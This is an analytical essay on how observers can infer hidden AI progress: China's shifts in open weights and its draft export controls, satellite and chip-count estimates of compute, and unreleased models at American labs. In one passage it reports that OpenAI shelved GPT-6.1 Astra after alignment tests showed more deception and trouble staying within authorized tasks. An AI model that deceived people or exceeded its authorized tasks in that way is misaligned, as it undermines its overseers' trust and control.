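In the spring of 2026, shortly before DeepSeek released V4, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese developers were turning away from open weights because they had to make money. Alibaba had just launched two Qwen models only as paid services, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) was making GLM-5-Turbo closed source. Investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. When a company gives its weights away, other firms can sell access to the same model, and few Chinese developers can afford that competition for long.

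Several of the largest open releases so far came next. China Economic Review's *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that in early July Meituan published the weights of its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 and also disclosed the size of the cluster behind it, 50,000 Chinese-made processors. Moonshot followed with K3. On August 3 Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, and promised the weights for the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). ChinaTalk had expected smaller or weaker models to stay open while the best ones closed, but for a few months the opposite happened.

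Alibaba changed course on November 16, when it launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The new flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as Qwen3.8-Max, and foreigners can still test it through Alibaba's service. The closure does not seem to hide a great advance. Alibaba's own charts put Qwen4-Max slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on one coding test, but it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench, well behind the 67.2 of the open-weight Kimi K3.1.

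Officially, China still favors openness. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised Moonshot in late November for releasing K3.1 Pro, eleven days after Alibaba had closed its own flagship. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is four specialists' account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, where President Xi Jinping made openness a central theme of the opening speech. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach to some models as a business decision.

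Their statements are useful evidence, but they were speaking to foreign visitors about their own government and might not have felt free to mention pressure. In the same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* relays a similar report that the commerce ministry had talked to companies about limiting foreign downloads of weights while still letting foreigners use the models as a service. Graylin saw three possible explanations for the contradiction: the laboratories had not yet heard, the government was divided, or it was considering something narrower than a general closure.

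### The draft export controls of October 2026

The draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on October 16 fits the third explanation best. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry presented the draft as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

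The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data". It would also restrict the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of computation
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

V4 Pro's main training run used about a tenth of the computation specified in the first condition. K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, would have needed around 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, about five times as many as V4 Pro had. The other two conditions matter more for now, because K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters and V4 Pro ranks in the top ten.

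All three are still outside the controls, because the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the size limit, but it is closed, so it gets no exemption. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The restrictions would apply mainly when a company sells or licenses unpublished technology abroad, comes under foreign control, or installs an unpublished model on foreign servers. The government had in mind the recent case of Manus, a start-up that developed its AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Chinese regulators blocked the deal.

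The exemption covers what is already public, so it does not clearly protect the next large model before its developer publishes the weights. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company would still have to ask permission. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that the two companies had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". If that wording is accurate, the government can now permit or refuse the publication of weights. So far it has not visibly used this power to stop a large release. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is over the size limit, in early November, about three weeks after the registration requirement took effect.

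Registration could also widen the gap between what Chinese officials and foreigners know, because a company that registers an unpublished model reveals its existence to the government but not to outsiders.

### Researchers who cannot travel

People can reveal what papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and what a laboratory plans to try next. During the war, Heisenberg's Swiss and Italian friends passed on news that no journal would have printed. China has been restricting researchers' contact with outsiders for longer than it has considered restricting weights. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies there are asking senior AI engineers and researchers to hand over their passports, on the grounds that their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. The practice began at DeepSeek soon after R1 and had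 spread to other private companies by 2026. Chinese authorities have also warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, for fear that they would leak technical information or be detained by American officials.

Some companies present the passport rule as their own policy and others as government guidance, so outsiders can't always tell who imposed it. The rule is still the clearest sign of state control, because a company worried only about trade secrets would have less reason to keep its researchers in the country, where domestic rivals could hire them anyway.

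The curbs have not ended personal contact, because foreigners can still travel to China. Graylin reported after visiting Shanghai that DeepSeek intended to keep publishing weights and was moving toward models that handle images and sound as well as text. But fewer people can take part in conversations at a conference the Chinese government hosts, and those conversations are easier to supervise than a chance meeting abroad.

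### Reading the silence

Flerov concluded from the missing fission papers that other countries were working on a bomb, and he was right about one of the two he suspected. A closed Chinese model in 2026 is weaker evidence of a secret advance than those missing papers were, because an AI company has an obvious commercial reason to keep a model closed, since it can charge for access. In 1942, physicists had few innocent reasons to drop the most exciting subject in their field, apart from the general move into war work.

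Commercial caution best explains why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, though this is not certain. Other developers had described Alibaba's earlier closures as business decisions, ChinaTalk had predicted such closures on financial grounds, and Moonshot was able to publish a larger model that same month. The timing makes state control possible too. Officials consulted Alibaba, among other companies, in July, and Alibaba launched the closed model a day after the public comment period on the export controls ended. If Alibaba publishes the weights once it has a better model to sell, the commercial explanation will look stronger. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all close their next flagships at about the same time, despite their different finances, the government will be the more likely cause.

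American physicists stopped publishing on fission while the *Physical Review* went on printing their other work. A secret advance in AI would probably show up in a similar way, as a promising method that disappeared from the papers of several competing companies at once. American analysts could notice this in China, where DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing their newest attention methods in 2026. Chinese analysts would find it much harder to notice in the United States, because OpenAI and Google already disclose so little about how they build their best models.

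## Chips, power and data centers

An AI company can stop publishing papers, but it can't train a frontier model without thousands of chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Vannevar Bush's search for German bomb plants by their power and cooling water failed in 1942. A nonprofit research group now uses a similar method to study data centers with commercial satellite images, and it works well for large sites. China's total compute is much harder to estimate, and published figures range from under 2 million to more than 5 million H100-equivalents.

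### Counting fans from orbit

The search for a data center usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one case in which researchers had read that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

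From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse, except for its rows of fan-topped cooling units and backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful for telling the two apart. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet of recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it to large cooling units outdoors or on the roof.

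The researchers measure these machines and count their fans. They have specifications for hundreds of commercial cooling products, from which they estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then they work out the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The next step gives the number of chips:

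number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a data center, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each to get the site's compute in H100-equivalents.

A permit provided a check on one of these estimates. A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit states that the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute remove 4.4 kilowatts of heat:

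144,480 / 3 × 4.4 kilowatts ≈ 212 megawatts

### How accurate the estimates are

The main source of error in estimating capacity from satellite images is that the heat a cooling unit removes depends on how it runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that a still image doesn't show a fan's speed. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

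Epoch AI has done better in practice. Its model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figure where that figure was itself an estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it with the same reference data. They think 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

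Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a larger error. The researchers applied their model for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The machines turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem, since they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

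On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. An older figure of 15 percent, from the database's launch, is still quoted. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported that the database then covered 13 American sites, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted the 15 percent figure with its date, November 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still used it in July 2026, with a larger world total.

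Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies have to file permits for equipment such as diesel generators and local governments often post them online. Rules vary in other countries, and without permits an analyst knows much less about what a company plans to build next. Anyone in Beijing can use the database, so Chinese observers probably know more about American data centers than Americans know about Chinese ones.

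### Whether a country could hide one

In its guide to data centers, Epoch AI calls the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt", because it is "substantially harder to keep a project of this kind of scale secret". OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, and satellite images clearly show its cooling equipment.

Today's large AI data centers are hard to hide because a rival can now photograph any building on Earth. Size alone doesn't make a project visible, since German intelligence missed the Manhattan Project even though it had about forty times as many workers at its peak. AI companies also advertise their data centers to investors and have to apply for permits, so Epoch AI's success in finding them is only partial evidence that a rival could find one a government wanted to hide.

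A trained imagery analyst, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, found satellite images well suited to following construction at a known site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The images are much worse for finding an unknown site, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, though thermal images might show whether a site is running.

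Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centers below about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents, can't be reliably detected. The largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.11 million by Epoch AI's estimate. A country could hide that much compute by splitting it among about a hundred small buildings, but linking many sites for a single training run adds points of failure, and every extra building needs staff who might reveal the secret.

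Electricity statistics are of as little help in tracking China's AI program as they were to Vannevar Bush in tracking Germany's nuclear program. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts would be about 90 percent of Britain's average power generation but only 2.5 percent of China's, so even a very large Chinese program would hardly show in the national total.

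### Adding up China's chips

Instead of looking for buildings, an analyst can count chips. In the spring of 2026 Aqib Zakaria did this for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adding up four sources:

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
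| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from about the sum of the four low figures to about the sum of the four high ones. That is too wide if the errors are independent, because the total would reach either end only if all four figures were wrong in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

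Legal imports are the best-documented part, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of this compute is in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls and sold in China until April 2025. China bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But its memory is fast, so it is arguably better than an H100 for running a trained model to answer users' questions. The total therefore understates China's capacity to run trained models.

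A single American decision on chip exports could also change how much compute China has. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping export controls, has calculated that sales of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale would at least be visible in Nvidia's accounts.

A ChinaTalk reader supplied a rough check on Zakaria's count of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China by linking to a Chinese government speech. According to the reader, the speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

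### Huawei's shortage of memory

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and outsiders can estimate its output from the parts it needs. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts while it could.

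Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and SemiAnalysis arrived at 805,000. For 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, which it reached by counting the memory available for each type:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
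| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. Together, the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia should ship in the same year. The difference is probably larger in use, because Huawei's software is less mature and its chips spend more time idle.

Huawei could have a bigger hidden stockpile than anyone thinks, but this would not change the comparison much. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. A more immediate problem is that any count of Chinese chips goes out of date. Huawei's production for 2026 is almost as large as everything Zakaria credited to Chinese companies up to the spring, so China's total in December must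 be well above that estimate unless many older chips have failed.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough estimate of chip smuggling, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the number from both ends of the trade.

The seller-side estimate uses indictments and news reports about chips that went missing on their way to legitimate customers. The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centers seemed to contain.

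Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. The true total is a quarter larger than the known one if investigators have found 80 percent of it, but ten times as large if they have found 10 percent. Epoch AI assumed they had found about 25 percent, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. After a discount for allegations that may be false or chips that never arrived, this method gives a median of 530,000.

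A second estimate, from the buying end, multiplies the number of dealers in China by how many chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of these dealers, some with a handful of chips and others with thousands. This method gives 700,000 chips, with an even wider range than the other estimate. The two figures are reassuringly close, but both rely on the same few years of investigative journalism.

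News of a single case, involving Supermicro, led Zakaria to raise ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is higher, at 480,000. Much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

Substituting the higher smuggling figure would raise Zakaria's total to about 3 million. The chips' usefulness is less certain, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled hardware and outsiders don't know how many of the smuggled chips Chinese companies have connected into large clusters. The Allies had the same trouble judging what Germany had done with its Belgian uranium.

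### Chips rented abroad

Rented computing power is the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's sum. Chinese companies can legally rent many chips that they aren't allowed to import, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all use data centers in Southeast Asia. Zakaria started from reported projects, the biggest being a cluster that ByteDance uses in the Malaysian state of Johor, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported deals. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

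DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor, is one of the world's five largest known AI data centers by power. Epoch AI puts it at 473 megawatts. Satellites can show its size but not who its customers are. The same is true of data centers in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies like Oracle and Amazon under agreements that are often secret. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them, but the owner is often not the user.

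The time data takes to travel seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using these foreign chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk thinks it probably does. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with each other, not with the developers in China, and Epoch AI considers distance fairly unimportant for both training and running language models. Chinese rules against sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested.

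### Working backward from use

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China's AI services need, without seeing Zakaria's figures. He put the work of answering chatbot users, business customers, recommendation systems and so on at 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips in service are busy only part of the time, and he assumed 55 percent:

237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 431,000

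One estimate of the chips China needs for training started from the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, raised them by half in case the company had understated them, and scaled the result up to include China's other developers. This came to 298 million chip-hours a year, or about 128,000 dedicated chips. The estimate of China's total need, including uses other than training, was at least 558,000 chips.

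Many chips are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve, so Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of the whole stock is at work at any moment:

558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

Zakaria's total was also 2.8 million (Corvino quotes it as about 2.7 million). But the match owes a great deal to the 20 percent, which Corvino based on conversations and on ranges that other people had proposed. He thinks anything from 10 to 30 percent is plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Spread over those 20 percentage points, each one moves the answer by

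(5.58 million − 1.86 million) / 20 = 186,000

This is an average. Going from 20 to 21 percent lowers the total by about 130,000, while going from 10 to 11 percent lowers it by about 500,000.

Corvino may also have counted idle chips twice. He defines the 20 percent as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. The compute in use is 237,000 for services plus an average of about 34,000 for training, and dividing the sum by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million. The 20 percent assumption fits rented chips particularly badly, since few companies would pay for a million chips and leave most of them idle. Corvino says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and their agreement is fairly weak evidence that either is right.

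### Huawei's data center at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) provides the best public look at a single Chinese site, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so those buildings are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four complete buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

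Small details in the images showed which buildings were running. Some of the cooling fans had colored ghosts around them, a sign that they were turning when the satellite passed over. Another image seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such signs to date the start of operations to June 2025 for the first building, May 2026 for the second and August for the third. It forecasts that the fourth will start in late December. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, so anyone watching had about twenty months' warning before the first chips were at work.

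Estimating compute from power required other evidence. Local reports suggested that about 76 percent of the racks in the area were occupied, which lowers the estimate for the three working buildings to 170 megawatts. Huawei's sales at the time suggested that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Cottier and Bye estimated the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute.

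A search of China's main data center regions found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the chips that Zakaria estimates are in China would fill 22 sites of that size. Unless the estimate is far too high, most of those chips must be in smaller data centers, in large ones that nobody has identified, or still in boxes, so a list of the biggest sites is a poor guide to China's total compute.

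Huawei's chips make Chinese sites easier to spot. Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, so a Chinese data center needs more cooling for the same compute and has more cooling equipment visible from above.

### What a chip count can rule out

Compute evidence is most useful for setting upper limits. If an American company trained a model on all of Colossus 2 for three months, the same run at Horinger would take about three and a half years, or about two years if Horinger's compute is at the top of the estimated range. These figures assume that Huawei's chips perform as well in practice as on paper, which is generous to Huawei. An observer can therefore be confident that nobody is matching the largest possible American training runs at Horinger, even without knowing what Huawei's customers are doing.

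Smaller runs are a different matter, and they can still produce very good models. DeepSeek's main training run for V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, and its chips had averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ a second each on V3. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents could have trained V4 Pro in

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 3.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds

or about five weeks. That is roughly the amount of compute that fits in a 10-megawatt site, at the edge of what satellites reliably detect. DeepSeek also needed compute for experiments and for the later stages of training, but it did not have to do all of this in one place.

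TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, to answer users' questions rather than train models. A satellite image could not have shown this plan, and DeepSeek could change it without altering the building. The chip count helps in judging the timetable, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, and DeepSeek's order would take about half of a year's supply at that rate.

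Insiders are the main source for most of what happens inside a rival's program, as they were for the Allies at Strasbourg. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models.

The hardest thing to infer from a developer's chips is how well it uses them. DeepSeek's redesign of V4 Pro reduced the computation needed for very long texts without adding chips. That saving is worth about as much as the difference between the lowest and highest estimates of Horinger's compute.

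## Unreleased models inside the companies

Outsiders can count a company's chips to estimate the limit of what it could have trained, but the count doesn't show what it did train. On August 14, 2026, outsiders learned that Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than any it had released, and that its staff were using it heavily to write code, run agents and generate data. Anthropic called it Model 2 and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That summer's tests comparing Chinese models with the American frontier could not include it because the testers had no access.

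### Why companies hold models back

Companies are still testing many of their unreleased models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Others are experiments. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these.

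A company may also fear what customers would do with a model. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives this as the main reason for offering it only to partners that maintain important software. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

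Cost can also be a reason to hold back a model. In leaked drafts of the Mythos announcement, which The Decoder quotes, the company called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it more efficient before any general release. Outsiders can't tell how much the expense mattered compared with the hacking risk.

Companies withhold some models because they behave badly in testing. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

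The remaining reason is commercial. If a model speeds up research, selling access to it gives competitors the same help. In 2025, Google's engineers already had a coding assistant that was trained on the company's private data and that nobody else could use. Keeping a model internal also protects it from distillation.

A missing release is poor evidence of a breakthrough. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was unusually capable, while OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in an important respect. Without the companies' explanations, the two decisions would have looked much the same to observers in Beijing.

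### The hidden frontier

Delaney and Acharya argue that the most capable AI systems are becoming less visible to the public and to governments. Companies usually test models for months before release, so their internal models are ahead of their public ones. This gap could widen as models become able to do the work of engineers and researchers, because a company then gains more by using its best model itself and loses more by letting competitors use it. Companies might never release some important systems. The internal models would also be the first with dangerous skills in hacking or biology, and would help build their successors. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require companies to disclose the capabilities and internal uses of their best models.

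Several models have come to light since the summer of 2025 that bear on this argument:

| Model | How outsiders learned of it | Release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | OpenAI announced its gold-medal result in July 2025 | Still internal on August 28, 2025, with months to go |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A data leak on March 26, 2026; staff had used it since February 24 | April 7, to selected partners |
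| Anthropic's Model 2 | A risk report on August 14, 2026, covering models up to July 15 | None planned |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports of September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved it | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Artificial Analysis ranked it first on October 28, 2026 | Selected users only at that date |

Mythos Preview is the only one of the five with a known date for the start of wide internal use. Anthropic gave it to selected partners six weeks later. The public had to wait for Fable 5, a version of the successor model Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic released it on June 9, fifteen weeks after its staff started using Mythos Preview. Even then, the safeguards passed hacking requests to the older, weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 at hacking, according to Anthropic.

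The olympiad model is consistent with a delay of at least six weeks and probably several months. Two to four months therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the delay between wide internal use and public access for a leading American model, though it depends heavily on one case. The delay can't be measured for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, or for Model 2, which Anthropic did not intend to release. Gemini 4 Carbon was hardly hidden, since an independent firm had already tested it.

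The table also leaves out every model that nobody outside the companies has heard of. Mythos Preview had been in use for 30 days when it leaked, and Model 2 had existed for at least 30 days when Anthropic disclosed it. Any such list will probably miss internal models from the last month or so, along with any older ones that a company has kept secret.

It is less clear that the hidden lead is growing, as Delaney and Acharya predicted. Anthropic's report said Model 2 was noticeably better for internal work, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's main capability index, or about a month of progress. It did much better on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, scoring 62.8 percent against 50.3 for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects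 that the index understates a model built for internal use. He may be right, but Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent on the same test, higher than its successor, Mythos 5, so differences of a few points there mean little.

### How outsiders find out

Accidents have revealed some internal models. Fortune (2026) learned of Mythos from a draft blog post that Anthropic left in a publicly searchable data store. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government office, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Leaks like these can show that a model exists, but the Mythos draft was marketing copy, so a rival would have been unwise to treat its description of the model as a measurement.

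Mathematics gives better evidence of capability. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical conditions. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* records that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Earlier that month Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two other standard assumptions. Their proof was a simplified and strengthened version of one from an internal Anthropic model.

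Heisenberg could suspect a bluff when he heard about Hiroshima, but a mathematician who doubts an internal model's abilities can check its proof without having the model. Still, a proof shows only that the model succeeded at least once. Companies can withhold which problems their models failed to solve and how much computing they used on the ones their models solved.

Securities filings are useful because a company that sells shares can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so it has to be more careful in them than in a blog post. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic warned in a filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then announced in an amended filing on November 10 that it had. The company based this on its expectations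 for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders got their best view of a company's internal progress from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, staffing figures, and data about training, such as compute use. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. They neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

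METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

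The published part of the evidence rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent range for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
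| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95 percent range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how many easy and hard tasks the benchmarks contain. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to public benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was 1.3 or 3.

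METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This agrees with Anthropic's April system card, which attributed the unusually large gains in Mythos Preview to causes other than AI-accelerated research.

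Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, what METR saw but could not describe included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvement in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

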